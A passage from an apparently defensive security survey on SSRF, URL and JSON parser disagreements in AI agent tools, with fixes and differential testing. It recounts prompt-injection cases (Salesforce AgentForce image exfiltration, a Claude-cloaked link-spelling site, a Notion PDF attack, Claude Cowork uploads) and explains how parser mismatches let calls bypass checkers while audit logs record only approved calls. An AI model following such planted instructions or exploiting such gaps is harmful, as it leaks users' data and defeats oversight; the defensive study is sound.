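These steps protect only the connections that programmers apply them to. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, wrote in October that five organizations had fixed SSRF flaws in their MCP servers after one independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported them. The five were Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

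The article describes missing checks rather than parser disagreements. Google's server for connecting models to databases did not restrict redirects or check numeric addresses, so a crafted path value could make it contact internal machines. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and received a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Google fixed it by adding a guard against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked address ranges.

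A check can miss a connection, as happened with JPMorgan's server for searching documentation. The server had two tools that fetched content. According to Mohiuddin, one checked domains against an allowlist, while the other fetched any URL it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched a URL supplied by the caller, so the original didn't need such a check.

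In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would all produce it. The cases from five unrelated organizations fit that prediction. But one researcher was looking for this particular mistake, so the cases don't show how common it is. Mohiuddin also says five US federal MCP servers have unresolved findings.

One remedy is to enforce the policy in a single component that makes every outgoing connection, so that programmers don't have to remember it in each tool. Claude Code's sandbox used a proxy for this, but the design was flawed because the proxy checked the hostname and then let the operating system resolve it. A proxy that resolves the hostname itself, checks the resulting IP address and connects to that address leaves less room for disagreement.

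Pinning also depends on where the lookup happens. If a tool pins an address but sends its traffic through a proxy, it may give the proxy only the host name. The proxy then does its own lookup, so the tool's earlier check has no effect on where the connection goes. In that arrangement, the proxy should do the check.

A firewall can add protection that doesn't depend on parsing URLs. If the machine that downloads files for a model has no route to the company's management network, a backslash or null character in a URL can't make it connect to that network. This would have limited the damage in vLLM's case, where the advisory's main concern was access to internal services. However, a firewall that filters by numeric address is a poor substitute for an allowlist of websites, because large hosting companies put many sites behind the same addresses and the firewall can't distinguish between them.

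### Answers that send requests

None of these controls covers a request from the user's own browser. If an assistant's answer includes an image from another site, the browser may load it as soon as the answer appears, without a tool call or a click. An attacker who can influence the answer can put private data into the image's address, and the server that receives the request can record the data.

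Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects many such cases. The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's name for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could contain external images. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could disclose links that let an outsider download the user's files.

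A developer can try to remove dangerous links from an answer before displaying it, but the filter then has to recognize every form of link or image that the display program accepts. This recreates the problem of a checker and an executor with different parsers. A site can avoid much of this problem with a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the hosts the browser may load content from. The browser checks the address it is about to request against this list, so the same program does the checking and the fetching.

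A CSP can still fail if an attacker controls a host on its list. In September 2025 Sasi Levi and Noma Security showed that an outsider could hide instructions for Salesforce's AgentForce in a sales inquiry. When an employee asked the assistant about the inquiry, its answer included an image whose URL contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce's CSP allowed the image because its list included the image's domain, which had expired. The researchers had registered that domain, so they received the data.

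The browser read the address correctly and the host matched the list, but the domain no longer belonged to the party Salesforce had meant to trust. Salesforce corrected its list and added a control on the links its agent could produce.

An allowlist can also include a trustworthy company whose service accepts data from anyone. Willison gives two examples, both demonstrated by the security company PromptArmor:

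- Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, by default allowed its browser to visit a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests. An attacker could read the stolen data there.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own programming interface. An attacker could supply a key to their own account and have the agent upload the user's files to it.

Better URL parsing would not have stopped either attack. An operator adding a host to an allowlist has to consider who can receive data through it, as well as who owns it. In Claude Cowork's case, a rule would have had to distinguish the user's account from the attacker's, which a proxy can do only if it can read the contents of the encrypted request.

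OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes a broader approach by limiting the outgoing requests ChatGPT can make. OpenAI says the mode doesn't keep prompt injections out of the material ChatGPT reads. Willison approves of it because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgment, which an attacker could influence. The mode is optional and removes some functions, so it mainly suits people who expect to be targets.

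### Fetching only addresses already supplied

A stricter rule for agents avoids most questions about how to interpret a URL. Under the rule Willison describes for `web_fetch`, the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude, the model may request only an exact URL that the user entered or Claude's search tool returned. The checker only has to compare two strings, without finding the host or comparing domains.

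A tool that only visits URLs supplied by the user or a search engine blocks a common way of stealing data. An attacker's instructions might tell the model to add the user's private information to the end of a URL and visit the result. The tool refuses, however convincing the instructions are, because neither the user nor a search engine supplied that exact URL. It also refuses if the model changes a harmless detail, such as a capital letter, and the model then has to try again.

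The rule originally had an exception that let Claude also visit links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and a message telling AI assistants to spell out the user's name by following the links. The site showed the message only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to notice.

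Each request was for an exact URL that a page had supplied, and no component misread it. The model's choice of links conveyed the information. Each choice among 26 equally likely letters conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, and ten choices can spell a ten-letter name. The site generated more links as the model followed them, so the attacker only needed the model to choose the right letter at each step.

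Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally and did not pay Paul a reward. It fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links found in fetched pages. Strangers can still get their pages into search results, so the agent may read hostile text, but a page can no longer give the agent a set of links to choose from.

The restriction makes ordinary research less convenient, because much of it involves following links. An agent under this rule has to find each page through a search or ask the user to paste its address. That seems reasonable for an assistant that remembers private details about its user. Following links is less risky for an agent with no private data, so the stricter rule may not be worth the inconvenience.

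The rule also has to cover every tool that can cause a request. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram showed that hidden text in a PDF could make an agent in Notion, a workplace application, put a company's client data into a URL and submit it to the search tool. The agent could send data out this way because the tool accepted URLs as well as search terms. A rule that covered only the page-fetching tool would not have prevented this.

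Exact matching doesn't replace the check on the destination. A user who wants to attack the operator can type an internal address, and the tool would find an exact match. A link supplied in good faith can redirect elsewhere, or its hostname can resolve to a different machine. An operator who adopts exact matching to protect users' data still needs the connection checks to protect the internal network.

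## Keeping one reading of a tool call from approval to execution

A URL usually reaches a tool as one argument in a tool call, which is itself text that programs must parse to find the URL. If the checker and the executor parse the call differently, the checker may approve one URL while the tool fetches another, even if both programs would parse either URL correctly. The same problem can occur in calls without a URL, such as a request to cancel a booking.

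### What JSON leaves open

Most tool calls carry their arguments as a JSON object, which is a set of names with a value for each. A call to an invented tool that emails reports might contain this one:

`{"to": "ana@example.com", "copies": 2}`

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, gives a short grammar and leaves several decisions to the people who write parsers. The names in an object "SHOULD be unique", but this is only a recommendation. Bray warns that if a name appears twice, the behavior of the receiving software is unpredictable. Many parsers keep only the last value, others report an error, and some return every pair.

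The people who maintained JSON knew about this weakness. Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, wanted to change "should" to "must" but thought it was too late, and suggested that parsers that accept repeated names should keep only the last value. The 2017 standard contains no such rule. On a W3C mailing list in 2016, Bormann blamed the weak wording on fear of a political conflict with another organization's JSON standard, and said that receivers need not check for repeated names because checking would slow them down. Bormann also complained that the then-current standard's security section omitted the danger of checking one value and using another, and the 2017 edition omits it too. In October 2025 a reader reported the "should" as an error, but RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the report as rejected the next day.

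Parsers can also disagree about numbers, because Bray lets each parser limit the range and precision it supports. Parsers that use the common double-precision format agree exactly on integers from −(2⁵³ − 1) to 2⁵³ − 1 (about ±9 quadrillion). Beyond that range, one parser may round an integer while another keeps every digit, so a 17-digit order number could become the number of a different order.

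JSON also lets a writer replace any character in a string with an escape sequence. Bray warns that software may treat equal strings as different if it compares them before converting these sequences. Similarly, a filter that searches a call's raw text may miss a string written with escape sequences.

The standard doesn't cover fields that a call leaves out. Defaults come from the tool's schema, which might declare an optional `format` field with the default `pdf`. Some components add the default to the call, and others leave the field absent. The difference is harmless in the report example, but if the optional field named the recipients and defaulted to "everyone", a checker that ignored defaults would approve the call without checking who would receive the report.

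*The I-JSON Message Format* (Bray, 2015) defines a stricter version of JSON that forbids repeated names and lets receivers reject messages that contain them. I-JSON counts two names as duplicates only if their characters are identical, so it allows an object to contain both `To` and `to`, which some parsers treat as the same field. It also suggests that receivers ignore names they don't recognize, so that protocols can add fields later, but this is safe only if the checker and the executor ignore the same names.

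### Why each layer parses the call again

*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) describes the path of a call. The model generates the arguments as text, and the provider's servers turn that text into a tool call. Some providers then return the arguments as a JSON document inside a string, which every later component has to parse. A gateway that translates between providers' formats parses the arguments and writes them out again. The client library and the agent framework parse them to find the tool and validate the values, the checker to make its decision, and the executor to fill its own data structures.

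Each of these steps has an ordinary reason. A parsed object exists only in the memory of one program, so programs that run separately have to exchange text. Different teams write these programs, often in different languages, and each team normally uses the JSON library it already has. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found no component that was wrong when considered alone, but nobody had required the components to read a call the same way.

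### How often the components differ

Researchers gave identical inputs to 12 argument parsers and five schema validators to measure their differences. No two parsers disagreed on ordinary inputs. On 22 crafted inputs with repeated or disguised names, 43 of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers disagreed at least once about the value of the affected field.

That figure shows that ordinary traffic doesn't alert an operator to parser disagreements, as Sassaman and colleagues predicted for separate implementations of any format. It doesn't estimate how often two products would disagree in use, because a pair counts as differing after a single crafted input, and the 11 deployed parsers include three settings of Python's JSON library and two versions of one Go library.

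Two official MCP software development kits (SDKs) agreed on all 22 of those inputs. They differed over types and numbers, where at least one kit accepted 22 inputs and the other refused 21 of them. Most of those 21 were very large integers. A refusal by the executor usually only stops a legitimate call, so this disagreement is less worrying than if both kits had accepted the inputs but read them differently.

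The findings about defaults concern normal use. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers, most of them among the most-used in one public registry. Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) gave different arguments or different validation results across components. In only 17 of these cases, the validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. In the other 541, the arguments depended on whether a component filled in defaults. These schemas only make a difference possible, and many of the defaults are probably harmless.

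Models regularly produce calls that expose this difference. Six commercial models each made 40 calls to a tool with an optional field, and five of the models left the field out every time. A component that filled in the default and one that didn't would therefore have ended up with different calls, even without an attacker. In OpenAI's strict mode, which forces the model's output to follow the schema, every call included the field.

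Using real executors, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also showed that an attacker could exploit some disagreements to run a call the checker had not approved, while the audit log recorded only the approved one. Command filters have a similar flaw because they inspect a command's raw text before the shell rewrites it, as Adversa AI's *GuardFall* explains. SC Media reported the extent of the problem in *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

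### Two repairs to the MCP Go SDK

The official Go SDK for MCP shows why replacing one parser may not be enough. It originally used Go's standard JSON library, which ignores capitalization when matching names to fields, although the MCP message format defines exact names. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *MCP Go SDK Vulnerable to Improper Handling of Case Sensitivity* (2026), a proxy checking for the exact names could therefore miss a message that the SDK accepted. The Python and TypeScript SDKs would have rejected the same message.

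The project switched to another library, segmentio/encoding, in version 1.3.1. Three weeks after the first advisory, a second one, the GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON* (2026), reported that the new library distinguished uppercase from lowercase but ignored a null character at the end of a name. If a message contained the same name with and without the null character, the later value replaced the earlier one. Francesco Lacerenza of the security company Doyensec reported both flaws.

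An operator who promptly installed the first repair thus replaced one disagreement with another, much as vLLM's first repair had done with URLs. The second flaw was also rated more severe, at 8.2 out of 10 compared with 7.0 for the first. For the second repair, the maintainers had the library itself corrected and adopted the corrected version in 1.4.1. The correction also helps other programs that use the library.

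Both advisories list the weakness as CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", as does NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* for the first flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-27896* (2026), CISA recorded no exploitation of that flaw on February 26, again only a day after NVD published it.

A strict parser would have prevented both flaws in the kit. Go's newer JSON library rejects repeated names and matches names exactly by default. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also set it to reject unknown names, it rejected all 22 crafted inputs. But a strict parser in the checker does not help if the executor is tolerant and still receives the original text. The researchers reported three deployed products in which the check and the action treated letter case differently.

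### Parsing the call once

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose a "shared parse", in which the executor runs the object that the checker approved instead of working out its own version. The procedure has six steps:

1. Wait until the whole call has arrived. Providers often stream arguments in pieces, and a checker shouldn't judge an incomplete call.
2. Parse the original text once. If an argument is a string that itself contains JSON, and the operator has marked it as such, parse that text too.
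3. Keep only the fields in the approved schema, including inside nested objects, and fill in the schema's defaults.
4. Check the resulting object. A filter that needs text should read the text written from this object.
5. Give the same object to the executor. If the executor is a separate program, send the object in canonical form with its call ID and an integrity seal.
6. Log the call that the executor received next to the call that the checker approved.

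In step 5, the canonical form can follow Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785. The scheme forbids repeated names, sorts the names, removes unnecessary spaces and gives every number and string one spelling. Suppose the report tool's approved schema has the fields `to`, `copies` and `format`, and the model adds a field of its own:

| Stage | The arguments |
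|---|---|
| Text from the model | `{"to": "ana@example.com", "copies": 2.0, "note": "for Monday"}` |
| Only approved fields | `{"to": "ana@example.com", "copies": 2.0}` |
| Defaults filled in | `{"to": "ana@example.com", "copies": 2.0, "format": "pdf"}` |
| Canonical form | `{"copies":2,"format":"pdf","to":"ana@example.com"}` |

The order of these stages matters because converting JSON to canonical form doesn't apply the schema. Rundgren and colleagues note that JSON has no default values, and give this as one reason their scheme should avoid the problems XML signatures had. Tool schemas reintroduce defaults, so a program has to fill them in before it writes the canonical form. The scheme would also keep both `To` and `to` because they are different names, but removing fields outside the schema leaves only the approved name.

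The seal is a short value computed from the call and its ID with a secret key that the checker and the executor share. The executor verifies the seal before it parses anything, then runs the call only under that ID. A gateway without the key can't alter the call without failing this check. The executor also seals its result so that one call's result can't be mistaken for another's.

Rundgren and colleagues designed their scheme so that signed data could be sent in its original form. The receiver parses the data, rebuilds the canonical form and verifies the signature. This is safe if the receiver then acts on the object it verified, but it may not be if the receiver takes the values it uses from a second parse, as ruby-saml did. Sending the canonical text avoids the problem. The executor still has to parse this text, but there should be only one way to read it.

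### How the alternatives performed

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz compared the shared parse with simpler defenses. They used nine inputs aimed at particular combinations of checker and executor, then 7,412 generated inputs. The last column gives results for one combination in which the checker kept the first copy of a repeated name and the executor kept the last.

| Defense | What the executor receives | Got through, of 9 | Got through, of 7,412 |
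|---|---|---|---|
| None | original text | 9 | 361 |
| Validate against the schema | original text | 9 | 352 |
| Check once, then forward the original | original text | 9 | 361 |
| Parse twice and refuse if the results differ | original text | 1 or 3, depending on the parsers | not reported |
| Shared parse | the object that was checked, or its canonical form | 0 | 0 |

Schema validation stopped only nine of the 361 generated inputs that got through without a defense. Validation checks whether a call has an acceptable form, and most of these inputs did. The executor then parsed the original text separately.

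Comparing two parsers works better, but it catches only the differences between those two. It would be more reliable if one were the executor's own parser, in the same version, though operators often can't arrange that for a server someone else runs. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's calls complete, but it has no effect on changes made after the provider sends the call.

About 95% of the 7,412 inputs failed against the combination in the table even without a defense, so the shared parse reduced the number that succeeded there from 361 to zero. It also let nothing through in tests with other executors, including both MCP kits.

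Removing parts of the design showed that they were necessary. When undeclared fields stayed in the call, 48 of the generated inputs got through with one executor. When JSON text inside a string was not parsed, up to 148 got through. Without the seal, edits made in transit took effect on five of six executors.

The shared parse blocked none of 1,120 ordinary calls that commercial models wrote. It added a default to 200 of them, as intended. The 1,120 calls covered only four test tools, so the result is weak evidence about more complicated tools.

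### Approving one exact call

A person who approves a tool call is also a checker, and relies on whichever component prepared the text on the screen. Showing the raw text doesn't help much, because people easily overlook a repeated name or an escape sequence. An approval prompt built from the approved schema is easier to read, but it omits any undeclared field that the executor might still use. If the prompt and the executor share one parse, the prompt can be complete, because undeclared fields never reach the executor.

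The program also has to connect each approval to the right call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), an earlier paper by Santos-Grueiro, found three methods in current frameworks. One version of LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. The OpenHands kit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK uses the most precise method of the three, tying each decision to the call's ID and a fingerprint of its arguments.

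A fingerprint is useful only if the executor runs the object it describes. A fingerprint of the original text still matches when the executor parses that text differently from the checker. A fingerprint of the checker's parsed object doesn't prevent this if the executor parses the original text again.

In *Faramesh* (2026), policy decisions and logs use only a canonical form of the action, never the agent's raw output, so equivalent requests receive the same decision whichever framework produced them. *Agenra* (2026) includes a theorem that every dispatched call requiring individual approval has used up a permit issued earlier in the same task for that exact operation and those exact arguments. A permit works only once, even if the tool fails, so an agent can't reuse an old approval to try again.

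The theorem covers local dispatch, so if the tool passes the call to another program that parses it again, that program's reading needs its own safeguard. *Agenra*'s Python version compares short digests of the canonical calls and relies on different calls having different digests, while the Lean version compares the calls' structures directly.

If a log records only the checker's reading of a call, the log will show nothing wrong even when a different call has run. Recording what the executor received lets an investigator find the mistake, though it doesn't prevent it. An operator can add this logging before rebuilding anything else.

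### What the shared parse leaves to the operator

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built the defense, the attacks, the generated inputs and the checkers' policies. They assumed an attacker who knew how each defense worked, which is a demanding test, but they also played the attacker, so any kind of input they didn't think of would be missing from both the tests and the design. Outsiders can't yet repeat all of the work, because they are withholding the names and versions of several components until the components' makers have dealt with the reported flaws.

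The tested version handles only part of what tool schemas can express. It doesn't check types, so an operator still needs ordinary validation, and it doesn't follow schema rules that allow alternatives. Features of this general kind appeared in only 2% of the surveyed tools, but on almost a quarter of the servers. No surveyed schema marked which strings contain JSON, although 24 tools accept it according to their descriptions. The operator would have to find these arguments and mark them by hand.

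Dropping unknown fields can also change what a call does. Every schema in the survey accepted undeclared fields at the top level, so some tools may rely on them. An operator can instead close the approved schema, so that the checker refuses any call with an extra field. As with malformed addresses, refusal seems better for calls that a model writes, because the model can try again, whereas a call that runs without the field may silently omit something the user asked for.

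Refusal is also safer for ambiguous input in general, because a checker and an executor that share a parse can agree on the wrong value. If the parser rounds a long order number, both will use the rounded number. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend refusing numbers that change when a program reads them and writes them out again, along with repeated names and names that differ only in letter case. They also want MCP to require that every set of arguments have a single valid reading, so that operators don't have to make these choices alone.

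The seal does not protect against someone who holds the key. An exact copy of a sealed call can also run again within the permitted time unless the executor keeps a record of the calls it has already run.

A shared parse also treats a URL as an ordinary string. Canonical JSON deliberately leaves the contents of strings unchanged, so the checker and the HTTP client receive identical characters but can still extract different hosts from them. The program therefore has to normalize the URL before the check, put the result back into the object, and seal that version. Redirects and numeric addresses should still be checked where the connection is made, because the sealed call contains only the first address.

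## Testing whether the components agree

Even a system designed to use one reading of an address throughout depends on libraries that may behave unexpectedly and may change with an upgrade. A team can check its system by differential testing, which means giving the same input to several programs that should treat it alike and comparing the results. The team doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

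### Comparing the components in use

A maintainer can run the comparison in five steps:

1. List every component that reads an address on its way to the network, including the framework, the checker, the client and any proxy. Use the versions and settings that run in production.
2. Collect inputs. The parsers' own test suites are full of awkward cases, as the 2022 cross-tests showed, and the team can add past advisories and addresses from its own logs.
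3. Give every input to every component, on a test network that has no route to real services.
4. Record each result in a common form: accepted or refused, followed by the scheme, user information, host, port, path, query and fragment.
5. Remove differences that have no effect, such as capital letters in a host, and compare the rest.

Step 5 takes judgment. Reporting every case in which one parser records an empty path and another records `/` would make the important differences hard to find. But decoding all percent-encoding before the comparison could remove the difference that sends a client to the wrong host.

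Some components, such as proxies, don't list the parts they parse from an address. The tester can give them one and record which machine they try to contact.

For a checker and an executor, each input that at least one of them accepts has one of four outcomes:

| Checker | Executor | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | accepts, with the same host | none |
| accepts | accepts, with a different host | the request goes to a host that nobody approved |
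| accepts | refuses | the request fails |
| refuses | accepts | harmless if the refusal ends the request, dangerous if it doesn't |

Cases where the checker and the executor both accept an address but find different hosts are the most urgent, because the check has already failed. When only the executor accepts, the danger depends on what the program does after the checker refuses. If it stops, the worst result is a broken link, but if it treats the error as "nothing suspicious found", the executor receives an unchecked address. The tester therefore has to run some refused inputs through the whole system to see which it does.

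### What exit codes miss

Kallus and Smith (2023), in *dippy_gram*, tested six URL parsers written in Python: urllib (from the standard library), urllib3, rfc3986, Hyperlink, yarl and furl. Their tool is a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs and runs other software on them.

Earlier differential fuzzers of this type compared only exit codes, the numbers that programs return to report success or failure. An exit code shows whether a parser accepted a URL but not what the parser took it to mean. Kallus and Smith compared the parsed parts as well. One of their examples was a malformed address with a single period where the scheme should be, followed by `example.com` in the usual place. All six parsers accepted it, so their exit codes gave no sign of trouble, but they disagreed about the host:

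| Parser | Host |
|---|---|
| urllib, yarl, Hyperlink | `example.com` |
| urllib3 | the period |
| furl, rfc3986 | none |

The fuzzer started with 200 URLs from WebKit's test suite. For each input, it traced which parts of each parser's code ran. If an input took the parsers along a new combination of paths without making them disagree, the fuzzer altered it for the next round by changing single bytes or swapping one part of the URL for another. It ignored inputs that repeated an earlier combination, even if the parsers disagreed about them, because variations on the same bug would have cluttered the results.

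Several of the bugs came from reused code. Four of the parsers converted port numbers with a general Python function that also accepts surrounding spaces, plus signs, underscores between digits, and digits from other scripts. Three relied on it to decide whether a port was valid. The fourth, furl, checked the digits first, but its check also allowed digits from other scripts. By May 2023, Kallus and Smith's reports had led to two fixes in Python's standard library and one each in rfc3986 and urllib3, and many other reports were under review.

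The fuzzer also rediscovered the disagreement over backslashes, which urllib3 and yarl parse differently. Nearly three years later, vLLM's incomplete repair failed because of a difference between those two parsers. Testing vLLM's new checker against both of its clients could have revealed the difference.

### What carries over to other formats

The same method works on web requests. A request often passes through a gateway, which filters and forwards it to a web server, so both have to parse it the same way. In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 30 web servers and 19 gateways, seven of them cloud services. They made each web server return its parsed version of a request, and placed a program behind each gateway to return exactly what the gateway had forwarded. An earlier tool had parsed the gateways' output with a separate parser, which could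 interpret it differently from the gateway. A URL tester can avoid that mistake by recording what each component read or did.

Kallus and colleagues found 122 discrepancies and judged 39 of them exploitable. Developers had fixed 68 of the 122. To keep the number manageable, the researchers filtered out differences that the standards permit and kept only "durable" ones, meaning those that survived at least one gateway's rewriting of the request. For URLs, the equivalent test is whether a difference survives canonicalization. If the checker always rewrites a backslash before passing an address on, the client's treatment of backslashes no longer matters.

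That filter is valid only for the components tested. Kallus and colleagues point out that a new server could make a previously harmless bug exploitable, so a team should keep the differences it filters out and reconsider them whenever it replaces a component.

Refusals mattered most in a study of pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. Many machine learning models come as pickle files, which can run code when a program loads them, so sites such as Hugging Face scan them first. *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) compared the three pickle modules that come with Python. Two of them load files, and the third, which scanners depend on, lists a file's instructions without running them. The format has no official specification, so the researchers could only compare the modules with one another.

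They found 14 discrepancies. In 13, at least one module reported an error on a file that another accepted. These included all four discrepancies that the researchers considered critical, in which the scanners' module failed on a file that a loader could open. In one demonstration, the scanner displayed an error but reported no infected files, and the file's code ran when a program loaded it. A test that ignored these errors would have found only one discrepancy and none of the critical ones.

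PickleFuzzer ran for a week and then for another 12 hours with larger inputs, but it found all the discrepancies in the first ten minutes of each run. Sorting the output was harder than the search, because the first run produced more than 42 million reports of only 13 discrepancies.

### Testing a tool against its own description

A tool may have no counterpart to compare it with, but it usually has a description. ToFu, by Ananto and colleagues, uses these descriptions to decide what each tool should refuse. It has 74 checks, most based on MITRE's list of weaknesses. A language model reads the description, selects the checks that apply and writes the first test inputs, but it doesn't judge the results. A fuzzer then varies the inputs, normally for 60 seconds per tool.

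For tools written in Python, ToFu records sensitive operations such as opening a file or connecting to a machine, so its SSRF check can use the destination the tool actually contacted. That is a good model for testing URL handling, because the result doesn't depend on the tester's own parser. For JavaScript tools, ToFu relies mostly on whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused.

Of the 3,405 tools on 273 MCP servers, 343 had verified bugs. But ToFu ran only about 1,500 tools in each of three complete runs, probably because many of the others needed passwords or outside services. Among the tools it could test, the share with verified bugs was therefore closer to one in four than one in ten.

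Manual review reduced 508 candidate bugs to 253 distinct ones, some of which affected several tools. Only seven concerned SSRF. In the largest groups, tools returned hostile text unescaped (115), opened files they should not have (64) or let an input add false entries to a log (58). Most of the 253 are missing checks. ToFu doesn't compare parsers, so it could detect a parser disagreement only by its effect, such as a connection to a forbidden machine.

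The low SSRF count is weak evidence that tools handle URLs safely. When Ananto and colleagues enabled every check on every tool, they found 13 real bugs that ToFu had missed, including five SSRF bugs in one server for WordPress sites. The model had selected a check that works only on Python tools, and this server was written in JavaScript.

Testing tools this way can also do damage. One server deleted files outside its own folder during the tests, and another closed terminal sessions it didn't own. Ananto and colleagues recommend running such tests in a sandbox.

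### What a team keeps afterwards

A comparison applies only to the versions tested, so the team should pin the exact version of every parser, including those that other libraries bring in. Even small version changes can matter. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, who found widespread disagreement among tool-call parsers, saw versions 0.5.3 and 0.5.4 of the segmentio JSON library read some of the same inputs differently.

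The team needs to pin the version of the programming language too. Python 3.6 started accepting underscores between the digits of a number, and Kallus and colleagues found that several web servers had inherited this behavior when reading the length of a message. Their developers might have introduced the bug just by upgrading Python. Pinning stops security fixes from arriving automatically, so the team also needs a schedule for upgrades.

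For each past advisory, the team should keep a regression test that tries the original input and close variations of it, to check that the flaw hasn't returned. Google and Akamai each released a fix for one of the HTTP Garden's findings, and Kallus and colleagues then got past each fix with a slightly different input. The test should pass if the checker refuses the input or if the contacted host matches the approved one. A test that requires one parser's exact output will fail after harmless changes, and developers may learn to ignore it.

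The team should rerun the tests at every upgrade, even if only the client has changed, because a new client can disagree with an old checker. The team should also save every input that has revealed a problem, since a fuzzer may not generate it again. ToFu's three complete runs each found between 427 and 436 candidate bugs, but only 342 appeared in all three.

Logs extend the comparison to real traffic, which may contain inputs that no tester thought of. Each entry should record the host that the checker approved, the host and numeric address that the client contacted, and any redirects. The client or proxy must supply the contacted host, because logging code that parses the original address again adds another reading that may also be wrong. An alert can then report any mismatch, but only after the request has gone out.

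### What a clean result leaves open

A test that finds no disagreement may only have lacked the right input. Applegate and Kellas had an experienced researcher examine the pickle code by hand for about 60 hours without seeing the fuzzer's results. The researcher and the fuzzer each found 14 discrepancies, but only ten were the same. The fuzzer missed two that required very large numbers and two that required a precise relation between a value and the size of the file.

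The overlap between the two searches allows a rough estimate of how many discrepancies exist. Each search found 14, with 10 in common, for a combined total of 18. If the searches were independent, the expected total would be 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20. The true number is probably higher than 20, because both searches would tend to find the easy cases.

A test also can't reveal disagreements with components it doesn't include. A team that compares its checker with its client learns nothing about the code that displays links to users, or about an MCP server that another company runs and upgrades on its own schedule.

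Parsers can also share an error. Kallus and Smith found that all six Python parsers accepted a vertical bar in a host name, although both URL standards forbid it. Comparing the six with each other would not reveal this error. To find such errors, a tester has to compare the parsers with something else, such as a standard.

### Working from the specification

Recent projects use language models to turn standards into tests. In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model read each standard one section at a time and list the rules for valid input. The model then wrote tests that fell just inside and just outside each rule. They ran the tests on 38 implementations of five protocols and reported 42 anomalies. Developers acknowledged 26 of these as bugs and fixed 18.

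Singha and colleagues took some of their web server tests from RFC 3986, which advises software to reject an encoded null character unless it expects raw data. One server, h2o, answered a request containing one with a redirect to an equivalent address, which could send a client into a redirect loop. Its developers have fixed the bug. Singha and colleagues say checking the results now takes more effort than generating tests, because each protocol produces hundreds of discrepancies and the standard allows some.

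The model can also misread the standard. *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation* (2025) therefore treats a mismatch as a possible error in either the parser or the format the model extracted. It traces each mismatch to the relevant section of the standard and asks the model to decide which is right, with evidence from the text.

In November 2026, Keles reported in *Ephyra* 12 bugs in ada-url, the parser that Node.js uses. Nizipli and Lemire had designed it to fully support the WHATWG standard. Keles used property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule and a program generates inputs that might break it. One rule was that if ada-url parses an address and writes it out unchanged, a reference implementation of the standard should do the same. Several of the bugs were in a companion feature that matches addresses against patterns. Another was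 in a function that sets a host and port together, which could change the host, drop the port and still report success if the new value was too long.

Developers can generate parsers from a formal grammar instead of testing handwritten ones. Two components that use the same generated parser will split every address identically. But a parser generated from RFC 3986 would reject every malformed address, and the WHATWG standard has no formal grammar. HTTP has a related problem because its grammar binds only message senders. Kallus and colleagues want its standards to include a second formal grammar for what receivers may accept.

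Researchers have also proved parsers correct for other formats. *A Verified Packrat Parser Interpreter for Parsing Expression Grammars* (2020) concerns grammars in which the parser tries alternatives in a fixed order, so a string can't have two readings. It cites EverParse, a 2019 project that produced verified parsers for security-sensitive message formats.

Such proofs used to take experts years, but AI has greatly reduced the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. However, a proof covers only the property it states, so a parser proven never to corrupt memory can still extract the wrong host. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Keles warns that people mean many things by "formally verified" and that verified systems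 can still have bugs. Keles's tests found two bugs in Cedar, a verified engine for access policies.

There seems to be no published proof of correctness for a complete URL parser. Even with such proofs, a checker proven correct under RFC 3986 and a client proven correct under the WHATWG standard would still disagree about some addresses. A proof that the two agree on the host would be more useful. It would show that host_checker(C(s)) = host_client(C(s)) for every input s that the checker approves, where C(s) is the string the checker writes out for s. vLLM's second repair depends on this property for urllib3 and yarl. A team without a proof can still test the property on generated addresses, much as Keles tested ada-url against the reference implementation.
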